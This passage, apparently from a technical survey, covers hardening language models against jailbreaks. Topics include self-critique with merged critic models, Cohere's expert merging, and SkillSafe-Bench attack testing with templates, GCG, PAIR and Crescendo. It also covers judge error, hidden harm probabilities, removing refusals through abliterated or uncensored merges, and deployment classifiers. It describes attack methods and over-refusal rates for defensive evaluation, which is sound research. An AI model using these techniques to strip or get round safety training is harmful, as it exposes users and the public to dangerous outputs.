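1. The model answers a prompt that contains a jailbreak.
2. A second prompt asks it to identify what is harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer.
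3. A third prompt asks it to rewrite the answer without those faults.

A chat model may be a poor judge of its own answers, so Gallego also used Prometheus 2, a family of models fine-tuned from Mistral's chat models to judge responses. In one version of the defence, Prometheus wrote the criticism and the chat model did the other two steps. That requires running two models, so another version averaged their weights equally, and the merged model carried out all three steps. Gallego did not try other merge coefficients.

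The tests combined harmful instructions from AdvBench with jailbreaks posted on internet forums. A classifier, Llama Guard 2, labelled each final response as safe or unsafe. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B.

| Defence | Mistral-7B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 70 |
| Self-critique | 79 | 10 |
| Critique by the separate critic | 54 | 4 |
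| Merge, no critique | 88 | 79 |
| Merge with self-critique | 21 | 0 |

Merging alone lowered attack success by only 3 points on Mistral-7B and raised it by 9 points on Mixtral, so the table doesn't support Gallego's claim that the merged models are more robust even without rewriting. These results aren't surprising, because the critic had learned to judge answers rather than refuse requests.

The benefit appeared only when the merged model criticised and rewrote its answers. In one example, a jailbreak got both versions of Mixtral to help with hacking into a government database. The original model's rewrite still explained how an attacker could guess passwords, while the merged model's rewrite suggested courses in ethical hacking.

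On Mistral-7B, the merged model also had a lower attack success rate than the two separate models working together (21% against 54%). It may have been better at both criticising and rewriting, perhaps because merging had made it stronger in general. Its average score on six ordinary benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 60.6%, and its school mathematics score from 14.3% to 35.4%. On Mixtral, merging barely changed the benchmark average, and there was less room for improvement because self-critique alone had already cut attack success to 10%.

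### What the merge and the training each contributed

Self-critique is slow because the model has to write three responses to every request. Gallego therefore trained the 7B model to give the rewritten answer straight away. The training used LoRA and DPO on 468 adversarial prompts, with the rewrite as the preferred response and the original answer as the rejected one. It needed no human labels.

Gallego trained both the original Mistral-7B and the merged model in this way, each on its own rewrites. These are their attack success rates, in percent:

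| Model after training | Jailbreaks used in training | New jailbreaks | Attack using an example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Mistral-7B | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Merged with the critic | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first column of results pairs the training jailbreaks with new harmful instructions. On these prompts, fine-tuning cut attack success on the original model from 91% to 2%, and merging with the critic before fine-tuning brought no further improvement. The merge may have helped against unfamiliar attacks, where the two fine-tuned models differed by 4 and 8 points. But Gallego does not give the number of test prompts, and if there were 50, a 4-point gap would amount to two responses.

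Gallego suggests that the merged model did better because its rewrites were better training data. It might also have started from better weights. Training the original Mistral-7B on the merged model's rewrites would have separated these explanations.

Training may work even when the rewrites are poor. When the original Mistral-7B criticised itself, 79% of its final answers to the test prompts were still unsafe. If its rewritten answers to the training prompts were unsafe about as often, most of the "preferred" responses in its training data were harmful too, yet training on them worked. DPO learns from the difference between two responses, so a rewrite that is only vaguer or more cautious than the original could still teach the model to be more careful.

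The critic's training data might also have included the test questions. Gallego compared the safety-related prompts in that data with AdvBench and found no close matches.

A larger concern is that the paper doesn't report false refusals or general ability after the final training. The DPO training prompts were all adversarial, with no harmless prompts that resembled them. When Jiang and colleagues trained a model only on harmful prompts and general data, it refused more than half of the harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. Gallego's models might also refuse such requests, and their attack success rates would be just as low if they did.

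The jailbreaks that were new to the model still came from a fixed collection, and nobody revised any of the attacks after seeing how the model responded. Gallego left automatic jailbreak generation to future work. The 2% figure therefore shows resistance only to a few known kinds of attack, and attackers who adapted have broken other defences that had similar scores.

### Command A's safety policy and safety expert

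*Command A* (2025) describes how Cohere built a 111-billion-parameter model for business use. The model's safety policy covers violence and hate, misinformation, self-harm, child sexual exploitation, and sexual content. By default, the model should answer factual questions about these subjects but not produce anything that encourages or enables harm.

Business customers can choose between two safety modes, which Cohere sets through instructions placed before the conversation. The contextual mode is close to the default but permits sexual content. The strict mode rules out all five subjects and profanity. A newspaper editing articles with the model needs different limits from a company using it for customer service, and the modes let both use the same weights.

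Cohere trained Command A in six stages:

1. Train the pre-trained model to follow instructions.
2. Make six copies and use supervised fine-tuning to turn them into experts in code, safety, mathematics, multilingual work, answering from retrieved documents, and general work with long texts.
3. Merge the six experts.
4. Make six copies of the merged model and train each in one of the same fields, using preference data or rewards.
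5. Merge again.
6. Polish the result with further training.

The safety expert was therefore trained twice, with a merge in between. Its data mixed refusals with requests that the model should answer, both factual questions about sensitive subjects and harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones in wording and structure. Cohere also taught the model not to apologise when it refuses, since apologies are a common quirk of safety datasets. Apologies are also among the stock phrases that Kim and Kim linked to false refusals.

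In the second round, the safety expert's loss had two equally weighted parts:

L = L_preference(helpful responses) + L_SFT(safe responses)

The preference loss was IPO, a method related to DPO, and it rewarded the model for answering requests it should answer. The supervised loss reinforced refusals and other safe responses. Cohere used both losses this way because supervised training was more efficient at making the model safe, while preference training was crucial for limiting false refusals. DPO and IPO performed similarly, and a third preference loss, SLiC, gave a worse balance between refusing too much and too little.

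This comparison, made on models of 8 and 111 billion weights, is useful evidence on how to choose between supervised and preference training. However, *Command A* gives no figures for it, and it concerns the balance between safe and helpful answers, not resistance to jailbreaks.

### Finding the merge coefficients

Cohere combined the experts by linear averaging, with coefficients that add up to 1. Its engineers searched for the coefficients by manual trial and error. If a merged model was weak in one field, they raised the coefficient of the expert in that field, and they also tried small changes around the best combination. SLERP and task vectors brought no significant improvement.

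Raising the safety expert's coefficient usually makes the merged model safer, but it takes weight away from the other five experts. Cohere found the resulting losses much harder to predict than the gains. Its engineers looked for experts that were damaging others by making "leave-one-out" merges, each omitting one expert. Suppose the full merge scores 70 on code, and the merge without the safety expert scores 78. Then the safety expert is probably interfering with the code expert, and the developer can change how one of them is trained.

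Cohere added a small amount of data from other fields to each expert's training to make the experts more compatible. It also noticed that small differences in style or formatting between the experts' shared data could cause interference. It concluded that keeping the experts consistent mattered more than making each one as good as possible.

Merging lowered the experts' performance by only 1.8% on average, with the largest drop in code. Even large changes to the coefficients moved scores in a field by only 2% to 3%. Choudhary and colleagues got a much worse result with a model of one billion weights, where merging almost erased one of two safety skills. Command A is about a hundred times larger, and its experts shared some of their training data. Cohere also tuned the coefficients, while Choudhary and colleagues always used equal ones. Any of these differences might explain the better result.

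The merge took little compute. Testing was the bottleneck because the team had to run the candidate models to obtain the roughly 500 measurements it tracked.

### Polishing and the safety results

Averaged weights may not be at a low point of the loss. Cohere found that a few steps of supervised training, at a learning rate 10 to 20 times lower than normal, brought many scores back to the experts' level or higher.

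In the full polishing stage, the model wrote four responses to each prompt, and a reward model trained on human preferences picked the best one for supervised training. Cohere then alternated between preference training on stored responses and reinforcement learning on new ones, because each method tended to correct problems that the other had introduced. It continued until human preference scores stopped improving.

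According to *Command A*, polishing, which follows the last merge, had the biggest effect on the model's ability to respond safely and helpfully. This is surprising because Cohere describes the stage mainly as a way to improve style and repair damage from merging. One possible reason is that the people whose preferences trained the reward model disliked both harmful answers and needless refusals.

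The next table shows results for the finished model without any safety mode, in percent. The previous Cohere model is Command R+ Refresh.

| Model | Safe responses (higher is better) | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Cohere's harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 70.4 | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Previous Cohere model | 30.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.0 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 71.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
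| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.5 | 1.2 | 3.5 |

Command A was far safer than its predecessor and refused fewer XSTest prompts. It ranked third for safety among the large models Cohere tested, and Qwen 2.5 was slightly better in all three columns. Cohere's own harmless prompts are a harder test for Command A than for its rivals, because the company found them by probing its previous model for false refusals.

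The overall safety score hides large differences between subjects. Command A responded safely to 89.7% of prompts about violence and hate and 87.5% of those about child sexual exploitation, but only 67.9% for misinformation, 63.1% for sexual content and 61.2% for self-harm. Cohere says the overall score weights the five subjects equally, but these five figures average 73.9%, not the reported 70.4%. The other large models' figures don't match their overall scores either. Recalculating the averages leaves Command A in third place, but its gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet grows from about 10 points to 17.

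Cohere also compared pairs of models on the same prompts, and Command A beat every other large model. But when both answers were safe, the better-written one won. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often gave a safe but generic refusal, so it won only 26.4% of its comparisons with Command A despite its higher safety score.

Cohere scores the safety modes by averaging the share of permitted requests that the model answers and the share of forbidden requests that it refuses. In strict mode the average was 87.5% and the model refused 10.2% of permitted requests, which implies that it refused about 85% of forbidden ones. In contextual mode the average was 75.4% and the model refused 8.3% of permitted requests, which implies that it refused only about 59% of forbidden ones.

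These results do not measure resistance to attack, because Cohere used prompts likely to elicit unsafe content but reports no jailbreak tests. An attacker would probably raise the share of unsafe responses above the 30% measured. The results also don't show how much merging contributed, because Cohere did not train a comparable model on the pooled data of all six experts. Comparing Command A with the previous Cohere model doesn't isolate the effect of merging either, since the two differed in many other ways.

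### Which step should come last

Gallego and Cohere both merged models and finished with training. Gallego merged once and used the merge to produce better data for that training. Cohere merged to combine skills that it had already trained, then trained again to repair the merged model.

Whether a merged model needs more training seems to depend on the merge. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a language model for business use, built by merging three experts in two SLERP steps. Its developers then tried a short round of supervised training to fix formatting errors, but dropped it after finding no net improvement. The merge wasn't meant to improve safety, so the result doesn't contradict Cohere's view that polishing helps with safety.

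*K2-Horizon* (2026), from a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is at the other extreme. The team built its largest model by merging five experts in a few minutes and then giving the result 330 billion tokens of supervised training. None of the five was a safety expert, and the safety evaluation came at the end of development. With that much training after the merge, tests on the merged model alone would be weak evidence about the model that users receive.

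Safety reports sometimes describe merging done for reasons other than safety. *JT-SAFE* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes a China Mobile model whose developers merged checkpoints (saved versions of one model) during pre-training to stabilise training and improve performance. The model's safety measures are in the pre-training data and the later supervised and reinforcement learning.

In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of combining a safety expert with experts in mathematics, code and tool use. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model and trained the safety expert on WildJailbreak and two other safety datasets, mixed with general data.

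Their method, BAR, averages only the parts that all the experts share, such as the attention layers. Each layer keeps the experts' feed-forward blocks side by side, and a small component called a router sets how much each block contributes to each token. After merging, BAR freezes everything except the router and trains the router on 5% of the supervised data. The scores below are averages over several benchmarks, and higher is better.

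| Model | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 |
| Safety expert alone | 94.6 | 22.4 | 15.7 |
| Plain average of the experts | 78.5 | 32.9 | 25.1 |
| Plain average after extra pre-training of experts | 9.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| BAR | 94.0 | 56.2 | 49.9 |
| One model trained on all the data in turn | 93.1 | 45.0 | 42.9 |
| One model retrained on the pooled data | 92.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 |

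Plain averaging produced a model that scored 16 points below the expert on safety. When the experts had also been given extra pre-training in their own fields, averaging broke the model completely, probably because their weights had moved too far apart. BAR kept nearly all of the safety and most of the other skills. Its safety score stayed between 92.9 and 94.3 when the researchers swapped in older versions of the mathematics or code expert. However, BAR produces a much larger model, which needs more memory and computing every time someone uses it.

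Morrison and colleagues argue that separate training protects safety, because reinforcement learning on mathematics and code can otherwise erase refusals the model learned earlier. Their results suggest the effect was small in this case, since both single models in the table scored within about 1 point of BAR on safety. BAR's advantage over them was much larger in mathematics and code.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that safety can survive later training. The models acted as agents with access to simulated tools, and all the open-weight ones scored poorly on safety at first. After some were trained for safety, the gains lasted through further training for helpfulness. However, Qi, Zeng and colleagues had seen ordinary fine-tuning weaken refusals in chat models, so it is hard to predict whether a given training run will make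 a model less safe.

How a developer selects a merge can also undo the safety training. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) combined a safety expert with other experts based on Qwen3.5 models and measured the share of HarmBench requests the merged model refused. For models with 4 billion weights, plain averaging never produced a refusal rate above 25%. Task arithmetic reached 50% and TIES 68.5%, both with experts trained for three times the standard duration.

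Greedy soup, a method that adds an expert only if it improves a validation score, reached 23%. The validation score measured accuracy on ordinary tasks, so the method could leave out the safety expert whenever refusals made the model less accurate. The same thing can happen in a manual search like Cohere's if the team looks mainly at mathematics and code benchmarks.

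## Testing whether the hardened model resists attack

A developer who has finished training and merging needs to know how often attackers can still get harmful answers, and how much difference the hardening made. It makes sense to work in this order:

1. Decide what the attacker can see and how much effort to allow.
2. Run static tests.
3. Attack the model in several different ways.
4. Measure false refusals and general ability.
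5. Have people check a sample of the automatic judges' decisions.
6. Run all the same tests on the unmodified model.

Ma, Shi and colleagues did most of this for SkillSafe-Bench, the benchmark for merged models that they introduced in *When Skills Meet Safety*. Their work is a useful example partly because they report what went wrong.

### The attacker and the budget

Ma and colleagues assume that a well-meaning developer has merged a new skill into an open-weight model, and that an attacker then tries to get harmful answers from it. The attacker can use the weights to work out a better prompt but can't edit them. Someone who plans to offer a model only through a chat window might test against an attacker who can't use the weights at all, while someone worried about tampering would have to test against one who can also edit them.

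For GCG, which optimises a string added to the prompt, they allowed 100 rounds of 128 candidates, or 12,800 candidates per harmful request, a twentieth of the standard number. GCG still took about three and a half minutes per request, or three hours for 50 requests, while a static test of a whole model took minutes. So they ran the static test on every merged model and GCG on only some of them. They kept the system prompt, the chat format and the way the model picked its tokens the same throughout, because any of these can change how often a model refuses.

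The researchers decided in advance to report a general gap between static tests and attacks if attacks raised the success rate by more than 15 points on average, with enough certainty. The gap was large for some models and close to zero for others, so they reported this variation instead and disclosed the change of plan. An earlier version of the test used the first 50 requests on the list, which inflated the gap to about 25 points. They corrected this by using a random sample of 50.

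### Static tests of 120 merged models

For the benchmark, Ma and colleagues merged each of three aligned models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) with a mathematics model and, separately, with a public "uncensored" model whose refusals had been removed. They used four merging methods and five merge coefficients between 0.2 and 1, which made 120 merged models, and gave each model 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. The table shows the percentage of requests answered, with the range across methods and coefficients.

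| Aligned model | Before merging | Merged with mathematics | Merged with uncensored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5 | 8.3–18.0 | 24.2–61.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0 | 6.0–8.3 | 17.7–55.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3 | 50.0–66.5 | 50.7–65.2 |

The merging method made little difference. With the same model, skill and coefficient, the four methods differed by at most 3.5 points. But each merge added only one task vector, so TIES had no conflicting changes to resolve, and linear averaging and task arithmetic were nearly the same calculation. The methods could differ more when several skills are merged, as Choudhary and colleagues found.

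In these results, the Qwen and Llama mathematics merges both look safer than the models they came from, so a developer would be happy to release either.

### Attacks of several kinds

Ma and colleagues then attacked selected merges using the random sample of 50 requests. In one attack, they put each request into six well-known jailbreak templates and kept the response that refused least. This attack succeeded 66% to 76% of the time against Qwen's mathematics merges and 22% to 24% against Llama's.

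Qwen was also more vulnerable than Llama to other attacks. GCG succeeded on 28% to 38% of requests against Qwen's mathematics merges and 6% to 12% against Llama's. When Ma and colleagues gave GCG 500 rounds, it reached 40% on Qwen and stayed at 12% on Llama. PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the prompt, succeeded on only 16% of requests against Qwen and 8% against Llama, probably because the attacking model was small. Simple templates break the same Qwen model about 70% of the time, so a test using only this version of PAIR would have underestimated its vulnerability.

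They repeated the test on three other aligned models. Each cell shows the attack success rate, in percent, before and after merging with a mathematics model at a coefficient of 0.6.

| Model | Plain requests | Templates | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 → 10 | 76 → 70 | 48 → 28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8 → 14 | 54 → 70 | 20 → 10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 → 2 | 64 → 60 | 0 → 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 → 14 | 16 → 14 | 28 → 32 |

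Merged Gemma answered only 2% of plain requests, the lowest rate of all six models, but templates broke it 60% of the time. GCG almost never worked on it. On Phi-4-mini, GCG worked better than the templates. A developer who tested only with GCG would therefore pick Gemma as the most robust model in the table, and one who tested only with templates would pick Phi-4-mini, but real attackers can try both. Ma and colleagues think that GCG with a small budget is a poor way to compare different families of models.

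The paper calls the template attack "adaptive" in places but acknowledges in a footnote that it isn't tuned to the model. It is closer to a static test with disguised requests. Much of the evidence from the six models is therefore about the difference between plain and disguised requests, and a developer could have found the weakness without any search. On Qwen's mathematics merge, a template with a fictional framing succeeded 74% of the time, and one that assigned the model an unrestricted persona succeeded 62% of the time. The other four templates succeeded between 6% and 14% of the time.

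A large set of known disguises is worth trying before running a more demanding adaptive attack, but it can't replace one, as Nasr and colleagues' results showed.

Some attacks need several turns of conversation. Crescendo, for example, starts with a harmless topic and then escalates. With a small model as the attacker, it got harmful answers from the original Qwen2.5-7B for 10 of 50 requests. Judging only the first turn would have caught one of these ten, and judging only the final turn would also have missed most of them.

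### What merging caused and what it inherited

The merged models inherited their weakness to attack templates from the originals. The templates succeeded on 60% of requests to merged Gemma, compared with 64% for the original, and on 70% of requests to merged Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 76% for the original. A developer who tested only the merged versions could easily blame the merge for the weakness.

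In other cases merging did cause the damage. When Ma and colleagues merged Phi-4-mini with an uncensored model, the success rate of the templates rose from 16% to 72%. Mistral answered 48% of plain requests before it was merged with the mathematics model, which was not designed to be unsafe, and about 65% afterwards. The rise from 54% to 70% on Qwen2.5-14B is harder to interpret because it amounts to eight requests out of 50.

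The same comparison helps avoid overestimating a defence. Suppose templates succeed 16% of the time against the original Phi-4-mini and 14% of the time after a developer adds a safety vector. The success rate has fallen by only two percentage points.

### How much 50 requests can tell

GCG succeeded on 5 of 50 requests against one of Llama's mathematics merges, a rate of 10%. With a different 50 requests the number might have been 3 or 9. Ma and colleagues express this uncertainty with a Wilson interval, which for a measured rate p on n requests runs from the lower to the upper value of:

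[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With p = 0.10 and n = 50, z²/n is 0.077, so the middle of the interval is (0.10 + 0.038)/1.077 = 0.129. The margin on each side is 0.085, so the interval runs from about 4% to 21%. Two merges that score 10% and 16% on 50 requests could easily be equally safe.

With 40 successes in 400 requests, the rate is still 10%, but the interval shrinks to between 7% and 13%. GCG's 0 successes in 50 requests on the original Gemma are compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, so the attack may sometimes work. These intervals account only for chance in which requests were sampled, and a better attack can push the rate well above the upper limit.

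Testing two conditions on the same requests gives more information than comparing two percentages. On Qwen's mathematics merge with a coefficient of 0.6, GCG turned eight safe responses into harmful ones and no harmful responses into safe ones. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the probability of such a one-sided split would be 2 × 0.5⁸, or about 0.8%, so the attack probably had a real effect. But Ma and colleagues compared 21 configurations without adjusting for the number of comparisons, and about one of those would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

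### When the judges are wrong

Nobody wants to read tens of thousands of responses, so automatic judges decide which ones are harmful. They make mistakes, and the mistakes matter most for models that look safe:

measured rate = true rate × share of harmful answers caught + (1 − true rate) × share of safe answers wrongly flagged

Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If a model's true attack success rate is 60%, the measured rate will be 56%, which is close enough. But if the true rate is 2%, the measured rate will be 6.7%, and most of the attacks counted as successful will be false alarms.

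Ma and colleagues used two judges, the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, and counted an attack as successful only if both called the response harmful. They also labelled 100 responses by hand. Their two-judge rule agreed with the hand labels 84% of the time, though some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

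Requiring both judges to agree matched human judgements less well than using the HarmBench classifier alone. The two-judge rule agreed with people 84% of the time, compared with about 53% expected by chance, which gives a κ of 0.66 (1 is perfect agreement). The HarmBench classifier alone scored 0.78 and Llama Guard alone scored 0.42. The comparison between Qwen and Llama holds under either method, since Qwen's rate was still about three times Llama's with the HarmBench classifier alone.

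An audit like this takes little effort, and every evaluation should include one, ideally with labels from people who don't know which model wrote each response. Ma and colleagues labelled the responses themselves.

Ma and colleagues concluded that judge error also explains most of the apparent safety gain from adding mathematics to Qwen and Llama in the static tests. HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted text, and its official test for these checks whether the response reproduces the original nearly word for word. Ma and colleagues had instead scored them with the same two judges as everything else. The sample of 50 requests contained 13 for copyrighted text. Across the original models and their mathematics merges, the judges labelled 21% of the responses to these 13 requests harmful, while the official check flagged none.

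The error also made the attacks look weaker than they were. Across Qwen's mathematics merges, GCG raised the success rate by an average of 17 points over plain requests, or 25 points when the copyright requests are excluded. Breaking results down by type of request helps catch such errors, as well as real weaknesses in one subject.

### Refusals that hide a chance of harm

Most tests generate one response per prompt, often by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Users generally get responses that involve some randomness, so a model that refuses under greedy decoding may still have a fair chance of complying when a user sends the same prompt.

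Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, estimate that chance from the probabilities the model gives to its tokens. For a prompt x, they want the total probability of all harmful responses y up to a certain length:

H(x) = sum of p(y | x) over every harmful y

There are too many possible responses to check them all, so the method builds a tree of the likely ones. At each step it keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold α, or until there are k of them. A judge labels the end of every branch, and the method adds up the probabilities of the harmful branches.

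The method treats everything it discards as unknown, so if the judge is accurate, the result is a lower bound on the probability of harm. The unknown part can be large. With α = 0.9 and ten tokens, the tree may cover as little as 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the total probability, and even less if it reaches the limit k first.

Kapoor and colleagues tested four open models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. All four had an attack success rate of 0% with greedy decoding, so a static test would have rated them equally safe. But the estimated probability of harm was 0.4% for two Qwen2.5 models and 21.1% for Mistral-7B.

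Small probabilities matter when someone can press "regenerate". If every response to a prompt has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 independent tries is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Independence is a reasonable assumption for repeated sampling from the same prompt.

Kapoor and colleagues account for attackers who change the prompt by taking the highest probability of harm over all the prompts tried so far. With 18 jailbreak templates, this maximum was about 91% for the two Qwen models and 78% for Mistral. Qwen looked far safer than Mistral on plain requests but somewhat less safe under attack. The hidden probability on plain requests is therefore informative, but measuring it can't replace attacking the model.

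They also sampled 100 responses for each combination of request and template. For three of the four models, every request produced at least one response that the judge called harmful. With 1,800 responses per request, even rare judging errors can inflate that 100% result. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000, it would mark about 83% of requests as broken for a model that never gave a harmful answer. The high probabilities from the tree method suggest that many of these successes were real, but a tester who counts the best of many attempts should have people check the responses judged harmful.

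The tree method needs access to token probabilities, which a developer has and most attackers don't. Kapoor and colleagues found the method useful for directing attacks as well. When they ran a search guided by these probabilities alongside one guided by a judge, the two together succeeded on substantially more requests than either did alone.

### False refusals and general ability

SkillSafe-Bench does not test for false refusals, which is its largest gap for anyone judging a hardened model. Evaluators could fill this gap by putting harmless requests into the same six templates and counting how many the model refuses. Jiang and colleagues' results showed that XSTest's short, plain requests would not be enough on their own.

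General ability needs testing too, because a model broken by merging can look safe. Ma and colleagues therefore report ability scores alongside their safety results, mainly from school mathematics, with a general knowledge test for some merges. They plan to compare safety only between models of similar ability. A developer who cares about code or long documents would have to test those too.

### SubSafe-Merge and the donor it missed

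Ma and colleagues also used their benchmark to test SubSafe-Merge, a repair for developers who have unknowingly merged in an uncensored model. The method estimates which directions in the weights produce refusals and removes the part of the task vector that lies along them.

To find those directions, it subtracts the weights of an "abliterated" model, a public copy from which someone has removed the refusal direction, from those of the aligned model. For each table of weights, singular value decomposition then picks out the main directions of the difference. If these directions form the columns of U, the repaired merge is:

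merged weights = base weights + λ (τ − U Uᵀ τ)

Suppose the safety direction is (1, 0) and the task vector is (−0.5, 0.3). SubSafe-Merge removes the −0.5 and adds only (0, 0.3). The overlap is the share of the task vector's squared length that lies along the safety direction, which here is 0.25/0.34, or 74%. A developer can calculate the overlap before merging because it requires only the weights.

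To check that they had found something relevant to safety, Ma and colleagues removed the strongest direction from Qwen itself. Qwen then answered 64% of plain harmful requests, up from 20%, while its mathematics and knowledge scores fell by only about one point.

The next table shows the results of merging each aligned model with an uncensored one at a coefficient of 0.6. The three figures in the attack columns are percentages for the original model, the ordinary merge and the repaired merge, in that order.

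| Model | Plain requests answered | GCG succeeds | School mathematics, ordinary / repaired merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 / 46 / 18 | 48 / 54 / 36 | 80 / 80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 / 31 / 18 | 22 / 34 / 16 | 69 / 71 |
| Mistral-7B | 48 / 59 / 48 | 50 / 68 / 66 | 49 / 49 |

On plain requests, the repair returned all three models to about where they started without reducing their mathematical performance. Lowering the merge coefficient on Qwen to 0.2 had left the rate at about 27%. But the repair barely helped Mistral against GCG. The repaired Qwen appeared to improve on the original, but the template attack succeeded 76% of the time against both. A version of SafeMERGE that deleted whole updates gave almost the same results as SubSafe-Merge on plain requests and template attacks.

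These conditions are also favourable, because the uncensored models had lost their refusals in the same way as the abliterated models used to find the safety directions. Their overlap was 99%, compared with about 0.1% for ordinary skills such as mathematics, law and medicine.

SubSafe-Merge's repair failed when the donor was a Qwen model that someone had uncensored by further training. On its own, this donor answered 63% of plain harmful requests, but its overlap was 0.1%, the same as for an ordinary skill. Merging it into Qwen raised the answer rate from 20% to 47%, and the repair lowered that only to 45%. GCG succeeded 62% of the time before the repair and 60% after. Another uncensored donor had an overlap of 32%. For that donor, the repair undid about half the damage on plain requests and none of it under GCG.

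This agrees with the evidence from Ponkshe and colleagues against a separate region for safety. There seem to be many ways to change the weights so that a model stops refusing, and directions estimated from one won't cover the others. Among six public uncensored versions of Qwen, five were clearly unsafe, with overlaps from 0.1% to 99%. Giving the donor some harmful prompts is easier than measuring its overlap, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it is also a more sensitive check.

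### Reading developers' own results

Developers of commercial models usually deploy them with classifiers, separate AI systems that block dangerous requests or answers. A jailbreak result may therefore reflect the trained model, the classifiers or both, and it is evidence about safety fine-tuning only if it reflects the trained model alone.

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier for Anthropic's Claude models blocks a particular jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". That figure covers one classifier against one known attack. It doesn't measure how often the model behind the classifier would refuse the same requests.

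Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the more permissive safeguards on Mythos as the only difference. If Fable resists a jailbreak in one of those fields and Mythos doesn't, the trained weights can't explain the difference.

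Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results with and without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in production. In tests of the model as an agent without those safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It was also the most willing to help with harmless and dual-use security work, so some of the difference may come from a general readiness to help.

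In its discussion of cyber safeguards, the same document states that Anthropic has found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Fable 5.1. These findings are useful, but they don't measure how often attacks succeed. They depend on how hard people looked and on what counts as critical, which Anthropic has begun to define in a draft severity scale.

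The classifiers add their own false refusals. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 rarely refused harmless requests, but Anthropic deliberately set the safeguards to block more than necessary while it works on reducing false alarms. Users encounter false refusals from both the model and the classifiers, so a developer who relies on classifiers has to measure the false refusal rate with them on and off.

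Classifiers can conceal a weakness in the trained model, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several versions of it for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), all built on the same checkpoint but with different safeguards. On a benchmark of requests for help with evading biological screening, every version with the full production safeguards refused throughout the assessment. An early version without the separate classifiers rarely refused these requests, although the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had refused them in the same configuration.

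SecureBio reported the problem before release, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on the task, still without the separate classifiers. Testing only the finished product would have missed the problem. The benchmark covers only one kind of request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats static and multi-turn jailbreak tests separately. A developer hardening a model should also report them separately, each with and without any classifiers.
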